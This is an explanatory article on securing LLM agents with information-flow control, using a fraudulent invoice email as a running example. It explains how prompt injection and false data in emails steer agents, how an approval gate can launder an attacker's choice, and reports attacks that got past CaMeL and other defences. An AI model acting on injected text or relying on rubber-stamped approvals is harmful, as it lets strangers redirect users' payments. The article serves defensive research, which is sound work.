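# When a human confirmation can endorse an AI agent's decision made from untrusted inputs

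## Untrusted inputs, integrity labels and the approval gate

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents have an approval gate, a point where they stop before an action that has consequences and run it only after someone approves. Whoever answers at the gate is the approver, usually the user and sometimes a second model. The approver's task is hardest when the agent has formed its proposal from emails, web pages or files that a stranger could have written. In information-flow theory, the part of computer security that studies how one piece of data influences another, confirming such a proposal is an endorsement, a deliberate step that raises the trust level of data, or of a decision, above what its source would justify. The approver sometimes has good grounds for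 that step, but in other cases the confirmation only makes a stranger's choice look like the user's.

The running example is an invoice payment. A user types "pay the Northwind invoice in my inbox". The inbox holds an email, apparently from the supplier Northwind, with a request for £1,840 and an account number ending in 4471. The user's supplier records list a Northwind account ending in 2093. The agent proposes the call `pay(account, amount, reference)`, with all three arguments copied from the email, and asks for approval.

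Northwind may have changed banks, but the mismatch is also consistent with business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate a supplier's email account to redirect payments or alter bank details. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* (2026), Australia's national cyber security agency counts this fraud among the most common threats to small firms. Criminals favour small firms because they often approve payments based on an email alone.

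### Tool calls and prompt injection

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request. The model returns either an answer for the user or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application then decides whether to run the tool. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. For the Northwind request, the application queries the model twice before the gate. The model first returns a request for `read_emails`, and the application adds the text of the email to the conversation. The model then returns a request for `pay`.

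The model requests a call and the application runs it, so the application can hold the call at a gate before running it. The loop is vulnerable because the application flattens the whole conversation into a single string on every turn, which sends the user's request and the stranger's email to the model through the same channel. Markers show which part came from whom, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat the email only as information. According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a prompt injection occurs when the model obeys text it should only have read. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported phishing messages that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader.

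A false account number where the real one belongs in the Northwind email can misdirect the payment without any hidden instruction. An agent that ignores every embedded command will still copy that number into the payment. Hidden instructions and false data both fit the threat model of Costa and colleagues, who assume that the user's messages and the agent's configuration are trustworthy and that an adversary can tamper with whatever the tools fetch from outside.

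### Why agents pause

Developers have trained models to resist injected instructions and added classifiers to detect them. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack but don't rule one out. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack-testing system, which consistently got past the defences of the company's own GPT-5.5. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises developers to assume that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of an injection or a mistake by the model. For example, either could cause an agent that can pay Northwind to pay anyone else instead.

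*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tools by itself in the Visual Studio Code editor and asks the user to approve the rest. The paper gives two common reasons for asking a human: to defend against attacks, and to comply with safety, regulatory or ethical standards. An approval may satisfy a regulator even if the approver noticed nothing, but it defends against attacks only if the approver can catch one.

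Asking for approval also interrupts people. Kolluri and colleagues tested an agent that sought approval for every consequential call on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, it finished only 24.3% of the tasks without interrupting anybody. People who are constantly interrupted start to approve without looking, so designers have a reason to identify which proposals a stranger could have influenced and ask only about those.

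### Integrity labels and how they spread

An integrity label records whose influence a value carries, which *Language-Based Agent Control* phrases as the question "what sources influenced this data?" In the simplest scheme, data is untrusted if someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered it, and trusted otherwise. The idea goes back to a model that Kenneth Biba proposed in the 1970s, and *SPA* (2026) restates it for agents as the rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Confidentiality labels, by contrast, track who may read a value.

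Labels travel with the data. When a program combines two values, the result takes the less trusted of their labels:

```
amount = email.amount          (untrusted)
total  = amount + bank_fee     (untrusted + trusted = untrusted)
```

Whoever wrote the email can change the total, even though the bank's fee may come from a reliable source. A more detailed scheme replaces the two labels with a list of possible writers. If Ann and Bob could have written one document and Bob and Carla another, all three could have influenced a text that draws on both.

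This bookkeeping becomes crude inside a language model because no one can reliably say which words of a prompt produced which words of the answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything in its input, so one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later output untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, because once every item carries every label, the labels no longer distinguish one item from another. The rule errs on the safe side, though, and unlike scanning text for suspicious content, it still works if the Northwind email contains nothing suspicious, as it might. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

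### The program-counter label

Influence does not need copying. A program can read an untrusted value, take one branch or another because of it, and then write down a constant:

```
if email.marked_urgent:        (untrusted condition, so the pc becomes untrusted)
    pay_date = "today"         (a constant, but the sender chose it)
```

The word "today" came from the programmer, but the sender of the email decided that it would be written to `pay_date`. To catch such cases, a system keeps a program-counter label (pc), which records how trusted the decisions were that led execution to its current point. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021) states that inside a branch, the pc can be no more trusted than the branch's condition, and anything the program writes there can be no more trusted than the pc.

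Untrusted input can also determine a value through a branch that does not run. Suppose `pay_date` starts as "Friday" and the email is not marked urgent, so the program skips the assignment. A monitor that relabels variables only when an assignment runs will leave "Friday" marked as trusted, even though the sender determined that value by not marking the email urgent. Garby and colleagues found the version of this fault that leaks secrets in CaMeL, a prominent defence for agents, and traced the pattern to an example published in 1974.

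An agent's key decision is the model's choice of the next tool call, so Costa and colleagues label the call separately from each of its arguments. If the model chooses to call `pay` after reading the email, the call is untrusted, whatever its arguments are. If the agent decides to pay before opening the email, and then passes the contents to `pay` without showing them to the planning model, the call stays trusted and only the arguments are untrusted.

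### Noninterference and the tasks it forbids

Noninterference is the strongest guarantee that labels can support. It means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, everything trusted is the same in both.

```
run 1: the email gives 4471    ->  the agent pays 2093
run 2: the email gives 9058    ->  the agent pays 2093
```

If the payee's account is the same for every possible email, the email does not interfere with it. Language models answer with some randomness, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of outcomes across two runs with different emails. As is standard in the field, they still allow untrusted input to affect whether the program finishes.

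If the guarantee covered the whole payment, the amount could not depend on the contents of the invoice. But the user asked the agent to pay the amount on the invoice. No agent can satisfy both requirements, however capable its model, because the request itself conflicts with the guarantee. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, meaning that no fixed sequence of actions and answers solves the task for every possible content of the data. Another of their examples is a request to read three emails and, if one proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar.

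Costa and colleagues classed 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack messaging tasks as data-dependent. When label checks were turned on, a basic agent running the 2024 model GPT-4o went from completing 98.8% of the banking tasks to 37.5%, and from 93.3% of the Slack tasks to 20%. Better planning recovers part of the loss. But many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the integrity of everything afterwards, so the check stops the transaction, as intended. The checks enforce a weaker property than full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for agents.

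Practical systems therefore need an exception, which for integrity is endorsement. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Its counterpart for secrecy is declassification, the deliberate release of a secret. Most software already endorses without using the word, since any service that accepts a stranger's request and updates its own records does so. Garby and colleagues built an agent that could endorse explicitly, then removed that ability. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, completed banking runs fell from 75% to 62.5%. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because each condition had only 48 runs and the margins of error were 20 points or more. The firmer evidence is that three of the sixteen tasks are impossible without endorsement, because they require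 the agent to act on an untrusted file through a tool that accepts only trusted input.

Once a system permits endorsement, noninterference no longer holds, and any remaining protection depends on the conditions placed on endorsement.

### Labelling the Northwind payment

The values in the example carry the following labels at the moment the approval question appears.

| Value | Where it came from | Label | Could an attacker have set it? |
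|---|---|---|---|
| The request to pay Northwind's invoice | The user | Trusted | No |
| Account on file, ending 2093 | The user's supplier records | Trusted | No, provided that incoming mail cannot update the records |
| Which email counts as "the Northwind invoice" | The agent's search of the inbox | Untrusted | Yes, by sending one that fits |
| Amount, £1,840 | The email | Untrusted | Yes |
| Account ending 4471 | The email | Untrusted | Yes |
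| Payment reference | The email | Untrusted | Yes |
| The decision to call `pay` now | The model, after reading the email | Untrusted | Yes, in part: the user did ask for a payment |
| A summary of the payment in the model's words | The model, after reading the email | Untrusted | Yes |

An untrusted label means only that the system has no grounds of its own for believing a value. The amount and the new account number may still well be right. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so an operator might choose to trust the sender field. But an authentic address would not show that the account number is right, because in one form of the fraud the criminal writes from the supplier's real mailbox.

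The user's request specifies only a supplier and a kind of action. The account, the amount and the choice of email come from the inbox. The one trusted value relevant to the account, 2093, does not appear in the proposed call.

### What a "yes" can mean

A user's approval might mean that a value is true, for example that the account ending 4471 belongs to Northwind. It might mean that the user wants the specific action, which here is the transfer of this sum. Or the user might only be accepting responsibility, and so taking the blame if the payment is bad.

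To raise the label of a value such as 4471, the system needs a yes from someone who believes the value is correct and has grounds for that belief that do not come from the email. To raise the label of a decision, it needs a yes from someone who wants that particular action, and wanting to pay Northwind is not the same as wanting to send £1,840 to 4471. The belief and the desire are hard to separate for a payment, because the user wants the transfer only if the account is Northwind's. They are easy to separate when a user tells the agent to forward a newspaper story. The user wants the story sent whether or not it is accurate, so a yes endorses the sending while the story stays untrusted.

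Accepting responsibility for a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for endorsing it. A manager who signs for every payment under £2,000 can accept responsibility for one without knowing anything about the account it goes to. The signature may satisfy an auditor, and it determines who answers for any loss, but it doesn't make the account number any less likely to be a criminal's.

Kolluri and colleagues build a related distinction into their agent, which can ask the user either to endorse a piece of data or to approve a single call. In their example, a user receives an emailed to-do list with ten items. If the user endorses the email, the agent can work through all ten after one question; otherwise it must ask ten times. But a user who endorses the Northwind email vouches for the amount, the account, the reference and every other sentence in it, for whatever the agent does next. Approving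 the call allows only that one payment and leaves 4471 untrusted for any later purpose.

### Laundering

A gate launders an attacker's choice when the choice passes through it and is then treated as the user's own. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden use the word for secrets that an adversary extracts through a legitimate release step, and the same thing can happen to integrity. In the example, a criminal writes account 4471 into an email, and the agent copies the number into the proposed call. The user, who remembers owing Northwind about the proposed amount, thinks "yes, pay Northwind" and approves. The system now treats the payment to 4471 as the user's decision, so any later check of whether the user authorised the account will pass.

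The same click can be a sound endorsement if the user notices that the records show 2093, calls Northwind on a number already known to be theirs, and hears that the firm has changed banks. The approval then rests on evidence that didn't come from the email. In the laundered case, the user would have approved any other account number just as readily, so the user made no judgement about the account.

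Garby and colleagues recorded a case much like the laundered payment. Across 1,296 attacked runs of their agent, only two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the agent reads a text file and makes the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The endorsement came from code that the model had written before it saw the file, with no person involved. Without the endorsement, the labels block both the attack and the honest version of the task. Garby and colleagues conclude that defences based on information flow cannot distinguish the original file from the attacker's, because both come from the same untrusted source and differ only in meaning.

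A human approver could in principle supply the missing judgement, and evaluations sometimes assume that one will. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeds against their agent on AgentDojo, and one reason they give is that they assume a human would review harmful calls and stop them. In the Northwind case, the labels can halt the payment and trigger a request for approval, but whether £1,840 then goes to a criminal depends on the approver's answer.

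## What information-flow theory requires of an endorsement

Researchers have proposed conditions on endorsement since the 1970s. Much of the work first concerned programs that release secrets on purpose, which carry the same risk as endorsement, that an attacker may exploit a legitimate exception.

### Biba's levels and Clark and Wilson's procedures

Kenneth Biba's report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives every program and every item of data an integrity level. In the strict version of the model, a program s and a data item o must obey two rules:

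```
s may read o     only if   level(o) ≥ level(s)
s may change o   only if   level(s) ≥ level(o)
```

A program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself, or change anything more trustworthy. A more lenient version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. This is much like the rule that one untrusted email makes all of a model's later output untrusted. Neither version has a rule for raising a level, so a firm that followed either one exactly could never let an emailed invoice affect its accounts.

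David Clark and David Wilson took a different approach in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Businesses, they argued, protect their books mainly by controlling how staff may change them. They divide data into constrained items, such as a ledger, and unconstrained items, such as whatever a clerk types in. Only a "transformation procedure" may change a constrained item, and a responsible person must certify each procedure beforehand. One of their certification rules covers procedures that take unconstrained input:

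```
for every possible input u:
    the procedure turns u into valid constrained data,
    or rejects u and changes nothing
```

This is endorsement by certified code. The certifier vouches for the procedure once, for every input it could receive, without looking at any particular invoice.

Clark and Wilson also require separation of duty, where different people carry out different steps of a transaction. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third records the invoice. Payment is made only if these steps were done properly. Unless several employees conspire, a stranger's invoice is rejected because it matches no order. This check protects the company because it relies on evidence that the invoice's author did not supply.

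The certification rule is hard to satisfy because the certifier has to know what "valid" means for every input. A procedure that pays only accounts already on file would satisfy the rule, but it would also reject the new account of a supplier who really has changed banks.

### Robust declassification

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001. They considered only whether an attacker can influence what a program releases, not what it ought to release. A release is robust if an active attacker, who changes data and watches, learns no more than a passive attacker, who only watches.

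An example from Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, shows a violation. In simplified form, a service holds a report back until a release date:

```
if claimed_date >= release_date:
    send(declassify(report))
```

The person requesting the report supplies `claimed_date`, so they can get the report early by giving a false date. The service is supposed to release the report eventually, but not to let a stranger choose when.

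Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic restated the condition for ordinary programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006). They write a program as c[•], where the dot marks a place where the attacker can insert code that changes untrusted data. M1 and M2 are two starting memories that may differ in their secrets, and a and a′ are two attacks.

```
for all M1, M2, a, a′:
    if    ⟨M1, c[a]⟩   ≅   ⟨M2, c[a]⟩
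    then  ⟨M1, c[a′]⟩  ≈   ⟨M2, c[a′]⟩
```

Both symbols mean that someone who sees only public data cannot tell the two runs apart, and ≅ adds that both runs finish. The formula means that if one attack fails to distinguish two secrets, every other attack also fails, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one attack over another. Requiring both runs to finish excludes attackers who learn nothing only because their own code has hung the program.

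A type checker, which examines a program before it runs, can enforce the condition. It allows `declassify` only where both the program-counter label and the data to be released are trusted. An earlier type system by Zdancewic checked only the program-counter label. Myers and colleagues give a program that shows why this is not enough. In it, untrusted data determines which of two secrets a variable holds, and then a trusted line releases the variable. The attacker can't affect whether the release happens but can choose which secret is released. Later rules for endorsement also have to protect both the decision and the value.

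### Qualified robustness

Full robustness rules out some harmless programs. Myers and colleagues describe a seller who lets customers pick which of two documents to buy. The customer's choice is untrusted and determines what the seller releases, but the seller doesn't mind which document the customer picks. To permit such programs, they added an operation, `endorse`, that the programmer uses to mark an untrusted value as allowed to influence what is released.

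When the program really runs, `endorse(e)` simply returns e. For the purposes of the definition, however, the operation may return anything:

```
⟨M, endorse(e)⟩  →  v        for any value v whatever
```

A program can now behave in many ways from one starting memory, so the comparison is between sets of runs. Each finishing run from M1 must have a matching run from M2, and vice versa. Otherwise, the formula for qualified robustness is the same as the one for robustness. Qualified robustness means that the attacker can influence what the program releases only through the endorsed values.

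In the typing rule and below, ℓ ⊑ m means that data labelled ℓ may flow to a place labelled m, and ℓ ⊔ m is the label of data derived from both data labelled ℓ and data labelled m.

```
v := endorse(e, ℓ)   is allowed if
    e is untrusted and ℓ is trusted
    e and ℓ are equally secret
    ℓ ⊔ pc  ⊑  label(v)
```

If v is a trusted variable, the last line holds only when the pc is trusted, so the attacker cannot control whether the endorsement happens. Attacker code may not contain `endorse`. For example, the rule excludes a program that uses an attacker's flag to determine whether to endorse a value that a later release depends on.

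In this framework, an endorsement records the programmer's view that the security policy does not depend on the endorsed value. The condition does not test whether the value itself is good. Myers and colleagues apply it to the game Battleship, where the opponent's move is untrusted and determines which square of a secret grid the program reveals. The program is right to endorse the move because the rules let the opponent aim at any square. The security of a payment, however, does depend on the payee's account number. A program that endorses whatever account number arrives by email still satisfies qualified robustness, because the definition allows for every possible number, including those of criminals.

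The paper also describes cases in which its definition is too lenient. Suppose a program reduces an untrusted number to 0 or 1, endorses the result, and releases a secret if the endorsed number is above 42. That release can never happen, but the definition lets the endorsed number take any value, so the secret counts as leaking under every attack. This hides a real leak later in the program that the attacker does control. The typing rules still reject the program, so the fault lies in the definition, not in the enforcement.

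### Attacker control and checked endorsement

Askarov and Myers considered the arbitrary values ad hoc. They also objected that any program that never finishes is secure under the older definitions, which makes those definitions unsuitable for servers. Their replacement describes the attacker's influence directly. The attacker's knowledge is the set of starting memories consistent with everything the attacker has seen so far, and it shrinks as the attacker learns. Attacker control, R, is the set of attacks that would have affected that knowledge in the same way as the actual attack. A larger R means less influence, because more attacks would have had the same effect.

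Suppose a secret number h is 7, and a program publishes whether u is below h, where the attacker picks u. An attacker who picks 5 gets "yes", and any other u below 7 would have given the same answer. The control set therefore contains the attacks with u below 7 and omits the rest. The attacker's choice mattered, so the program is not robust. In symbols:

```
robustness:                      R▷(t)           ⊆  R(t·r)
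robustness with endorsements:    R▷(t) \ Φ(t·r)  ⊆  R(t·r)
```

Here t is the run so far and r is the next stretch, in which the program releases something. R▷(t) contains the attacks that match t and then either cause some release or let the program finish. The robustness formula requires all these attacks to lead to the same release. The version with endorsements excludes Φ, the set of attacks that would have produced a different value at some endorsement. If the program endorses the outcome of "u is below h", every attack with u at 7 or above is excluded, and the program passes.

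The endorsement covers only that outcome. If the program then publishes how u compares with a second secret, it fails, because attacks that produce the same result in the first comparison can still produce different results in the second. Endorsing an answer about a value is therefore weaker than endorsing the value. Similarly, Kolluri and colleagues' agent lets a user approve one call without vouching for the email that led to it.

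Real programs seldom endorse unconditionally. They run a database query after cleaning the user's input, or accept a new password if the old one is right. Askarov and Myers gave this pattern, called checked endorsement, a precise meaning:

```
endorse(x) if e then c1 else c2

    type-check e as though x were trusted; call its label ℓ′
    pc ⊔ ℓ′ must be trusted
    in c1, x is trusted
    in c2, x keeps its old label
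```

The check e must read x, which is untrusted, so the rule treats x as trusted while the check runs. Everything else that e reads must already be trusted. The paper's example of a bad check is `endorse(u) if u = u′`, where the attacker controls both u and u′ and so can always make the comparison succeed. The rule rejects this program because u′ is not on the list of values to be endorsed.

In a program that passes the type checker, one can replace a checked endorsement with plain ones by endorsing the outcome of the check and then the value. In the program with u′, this replacement hides the fault because the outcome of the comparison is now endorsed, and the plain definition allows any influence the attacker had over an endorsed value. A log that records only "check passed" also fails to show whether the attacker influenced the outcome.

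These definitions still measure what the attacker learns. For payments it matters more what the attacker can change, and Askarov and Myers defined a counterpart called attacker impact:

```
p(c, m, t⋆)  =  the attacks a for which c[a], started in memory m,
                makes exactly the trusted changes t⋆
```

The baseline condition for integrity is that an attacker should not influence trusted data except by stopping the program. If very few attacks would have led to the same trusted changes, the attacker had a great deal of power over those changes.

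### Transparent endorsement and the sealed-bid auction

None of these conditions limits how secret the endorsed data may be. Cecchetti and colleagues showed in a 2017 paper that, without such a limit, the conditions allow plainly insecure programs. One such program checks a password by labeling the incoming guess as secret and untrusted, endorsing it, and comparing it with the stored password. Because the label permits secrets, a faulty caller can pass in the stored password as the guess. The program then treats it as the attacker's own guess and logs the attacker in, although the attacker could not have known the password.

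Transparent endorsement allows a value to be endorsed only if whoever supplied it could read it. This rules out what Cecchetti and colleagues call opaque writes, which are values that the supplier could write but not read.

The main example is an auction between Alice (A) and Bob (B), run by an auctioneer they both trust. Each value has a label with two parts. A← means Alice vouches for the value, and A→ means reading it requires her permission. (A∧B) stands for Alice and Bob together.

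| Step | What happens | Label on the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends her bid, `a_bid`, to the auctioneer | A← ∧ (A∧B)→: Alice vouches for it, and reading it takes both permissions |
| 2 | The auctioneer endorses `a_bid` and sends it to both bidders | (A∧B)← ∧ (A∧B)→: neither bidder can now change it alone |
| 3 | Bob composes his bid, `b_bid`, and sends it in | B← ∧ (A∧B)→ |
| 4 | The auctioneer endorses `b_bid` and sends it to both | (A∧B)← ∧ (A∧B)→ |
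| 5 | The auctioneer declassifies both bids | Both bidders may read them |

Bob cannot read Alice's bid after step 2, but in step 3 he can still set `b_bid := a_bid + 1`. The labels allow the assignment because the result is just as secret as Alice's bid. If Alice offers 100, Bob wins with 101. Some kinds of encryption similarly let people alter a message in a predictable way without decrypting it. Step 5 passes the test for robust declassification because both bids are trusted by then.

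The typing conditions of the 2017 calculus, a small programming language built for proofs, prevent this. A value starts with label ℓ′ and ends with label ℓ.

| Purpose of the condition | `endorse` from ℓ′ to ℓ | `declassify` from ℓ′ to ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Change only one half of the label | ℓ′→ = ℓ→ | ℓ′← = ℓ← |
| Keep the attacker out of the decision | pc ⊑ ℓ | pc ⊑ ℓ |
| Match reading power with writing power | ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→) | ℓ′→ ⊑ ℓ→ ⊔ Δ((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)←) |

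The operator ∇, called voice, converts a secrecy requirement into the corresponding integrity requirement, so ∇((A∧B)→) is (A∧B)←. The condition for `endorse` therefore requires a value's supplier to have at least as much authority as is needed to read the value. The operator Δ, called view, converts in the other direction. A program may release a secret only if whoever influenced the secret, or the decision to release it, has enough authority over the secret.

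For Bob's bid in step 4, the matching condition becomes:

```
B←  ⊑  (A∧B)← ⊔ ∇((A∧B)→)
B←  ⊑  (A∧B)←                      false
```

Bob alone does not have the authority of Alice and Bob together, so the type checker rejects the endorsement. Alice's endorsement in step 2 fails in the same way. The remedy is to make each bid readable by its own bidder, so that `a_bid` carries the label A and `b_bid` the label B:

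```
B←  ⊑  (A∧B)← ⊔ ∇(B→)
B←  ⊑  B←                          true
```

The auctioneer can now endorse both bids. Bob's trick fails before the endorsement, because `b_bid := a_bid + 1` would put Alice's secret into a variable that Bob may read.

Whether an endorsement is "transparent" depends on what the supplier of the value could read, not on what the approver sees. A criminal who types 4471 into an email can read that number, so endorsing it is transparent even if the gate displays only "Pay Northwind?" and hides the number. Suppose instead that the email asks for the user's internal purchase code as the payment reference, and the agent looks the code up and fills it in. Endorsing the reference is opaque even if the gate shows the user every character of the call, because the sender determined a value that the sender could not read.

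### Nonmalleable information flow

The formal definitions of 2017 compare four runs of the same program, using two secrets and two attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 | t11 | t12 |
| Secret 2 | t21 | t22 |

```
robust declassification:    t11 ≈P t21   implies   t12 ≈P t22
transparent endorsement:    t11 ≈T t12   implies   t21 ≈T t22
```

≈P means that two runs look the same to someone who sees only public data, and ≈T means that they agree on all trusted data. Robust declassification compares runs that have the same attack but different secrets. If an observer of public data can't tell the secrets apart under attack 1, they must not be able to under attack 2. Transparent endorsement compares runs that have the same secret but different attacks. If changing the attack doesn't affect trusted data under one secret, it must not do so under the other, so secrets never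 add to the attacker's power over trusted data.

Each formula also needs a side condition to exclude irrelevant inputs. For example, an attacker who is supposed to supply two different values but supplies the same one twice learns nothing from a program meant to reveal something. Cecchetti and colleagues call such an attack inept and exclude it from the comparison.

Neither formula works for a program that both endorses and declassifies, because an endorsed value may legitimately influence a later release. Nonmalleable information flow combines the two. It compares the runs one downgrade (an endorsement or a declassification) at a time, and only while the earlier downgrades have had the same results. Every program that passes the type checker satisfies it. In such a program, data that is both secret and untrusted provably never influences anything public or trusted, so no endorsement can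 make an opaque write trusted.

### The real-ideal account

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, rebuilt these definitions on different foundations. They mainly object that the 2017 versions depend on how a program is written as well as what it does, because they rely on a record of every `endorse` and `declassify` the program executes. As an example, they change the insecure auctioneer so that it always returns 0. Bob can then gain nothing by copying Alice's bid, and an observer can't distinguish the program from a constant. The 2017 definition still classes it as insecure because the code still contains an `endorse` of a bid that is too secret. They also think the side condition about inept attackers adds needless complexity.

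Their alternative comes from cryptography. The designer describes an ideal attacker, with only the powers that the system means to tolerate, and then shows that real attackers can achieve no more:

```
for every real attacker Ar there is an ideal attacker Ai such that
    ⟦p | Ar⟧  ≈  ⟦p | Ai⟧
```

⟦p | A⟧ is the observable behaviour of program p alongside attacker A. This behaviour consists of the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker leaks. Inept attackers need no special treatment, because an equally inept ideal attacker matches them. The older properties now differ only in what the ideal attacker may do.

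| Property | May the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | May the ideal attacker read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, but only with values of their own | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, but only with values of their own | Yes |

Kanniwadi and Myers call what Bob did mauling, which means altering a value as a function of data one may not be able to read. An attacker who can change data "only with values of their own" cannot maul. A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if the ability to maul gives an attacker no advantage.

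Programmers who use these type systems have long assumed that they can find the weak points by inspecting the `endorse` and `declassify` statements alone. Kanniwadi and Myers used the new framework to give a computer-checked proof of a version of this assumption. They showed that if a program passes the type checker, every real attacker is equivalent to one who can only supply values at `endorse` statements, without mauling, and read results at `declassify` statements.

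A similar theorem for agents would let a security reviewer concentrate on the approval gates. The existing theorem covers deterministic programs whose trust relationships are fixed from the start, and it does not protect against attacks that only keep a program from finishing. A language model's output is partly random, and users grant and withdraw permissions as they work, so the theorem is better evidence about the conventional code around a model than about a whole agent.

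### The conditions applied to the Northwind payment

The conditions bear on the proposed payment of £1,840 to the account ending 4471 as follows.

| Condition | What it requires here | Does the payment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biba's strict rules | Nothing that has read the email may change the accounts | No, and no payment based on the email could |
| Clark and Wilson's certification | A certified procedure handles every possible email correctly or rejects it | Only if the procedure pays accounts on file, which excludes 4471 whether or not it is Northwind's |
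| Robust declassification | The sender cannot influence which private data the payment discloses | Yes, unless the email can determine what goes into a field such as the reference |
| Qualified robustness | The sender influences disclosures only through endorsed values, and cannot decide whether an endorsement happens | Not if the model decided to propose the payment after reading the email |
| Checked endorsement | The check reads only trusted data and the values it endorses | Yes for a comparison with the account on file; no for a comparison with another number from the email |
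| Transparent endorsement | The sender could read what the sender supplied | Yes for 4471 |

Nonmalleable information flow adds no separate requirement for a single payment, since it applies the tests for disclosure and for transparency at each downgrade.

A human gate fits most naturally into this theory as a checked endorsement in which a person carries out the check:

```
endorse(account, amount, reference)
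    if user_approves(account, amount, reference)
    then pay(account, amount, reference)
    else cancel
```

Under this form of the typing rule, any untrusted material that the user relies on in answering has to be on the list of values to be endorsed. A summary in the model's own words is untrusted and not on the list, so it corresponds to u′ in Askarov and Myers' faulty check. Whoever wrote the email may control both the account number and the sentence that makes it look right. The designer can leave the summary out, or have trusted code build one from the listed values and the supplier records.

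The pc must also be trusted, so before it opens the inbox, the agent must already have decided to ask for approval. The scope of the approval also depends on where the program puts the call, because the three values count as trusted throughout the `then` branch. If that branch contains only the one payment, the approval applies only to that payment.

The theory does not require the check to be effective. The typing rule treats 4471 as trusted while the user considers it, which makes sense only if the user can judge it, but the rule does not test for that. Even `endorse(account) if true`, whose check always succeeds, passes the type checker. Askarov and Myers use a check of that form as a harmless building block for endorsing several values at once. A user who approves everything is equivalent to that check, and the resulting label is the same as if the user had telephoned Northwind before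 approving.

The strongest guarantee in the real-ideal account limits every attacker to supplying values at the points of endorsement. A criminal who puts a false account number in an email and waits for the user to approve it needs no other ability, so the guarantee does not prevent the fraud. Of the conditions above that permit endorsement, only Clark and Wilson's certification rule concerns the quality of the output, because it requires valid data or a rejection for every possible input. A user asked to confirm a decision judges only one input, but the corresponding test still depends on how the user would have responded to other inputs, and in this case on whether they would have refused if the account had belonged to a criminal.

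## How agents that track untrusted data implement endorsement

To carry out a checked endorsement, an agent needs a component that can pause a tool call, compare its labels with a policy and ask someone to endorse it. Several research systems and one Microsoft product provide one. They differ mainly in who endorses the call and what the endorser has seen before doing so.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES both use two language models, a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values but cannot call tools.

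In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, queries the quarantined model when the program needs to extract something, and tags each stored value with its sources and permitted readers. An instruction hidden in the Northwind email can change the value of the variable `account`, but it can't add a step to the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that takes the tool, the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A denied call does not run as it stands, though *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists user confirmation among CaMeL's mechanisms.

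Separating the models does not stop every injection. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies off on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose which tools the agent called, and two attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a piece of text, which endorses the value without anyone deciding to. With the policies on and GPT-5.2 as the model, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% with the policies off.

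FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner work step by step. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would change the label of the planner's context. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, have the quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format, or read the contents itself, after which every later decision counts as untrusted. The fixed format limits what an attacker can convey, since a choice among eight categories carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. FIDES can therefore be set to let such values through a policy, but an account number has too many possible values to qualify.

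### Approval after a blocked call

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the settings. A developer can set a tool such as `pay` to refuse untrusted context. If the agent has read the Northwind email and then requests `pay`, the framework blocks the call before it runs. If the developer turns on `approval_on_violation`, the framework instead issues an approval request that names the tool and the label responsible.

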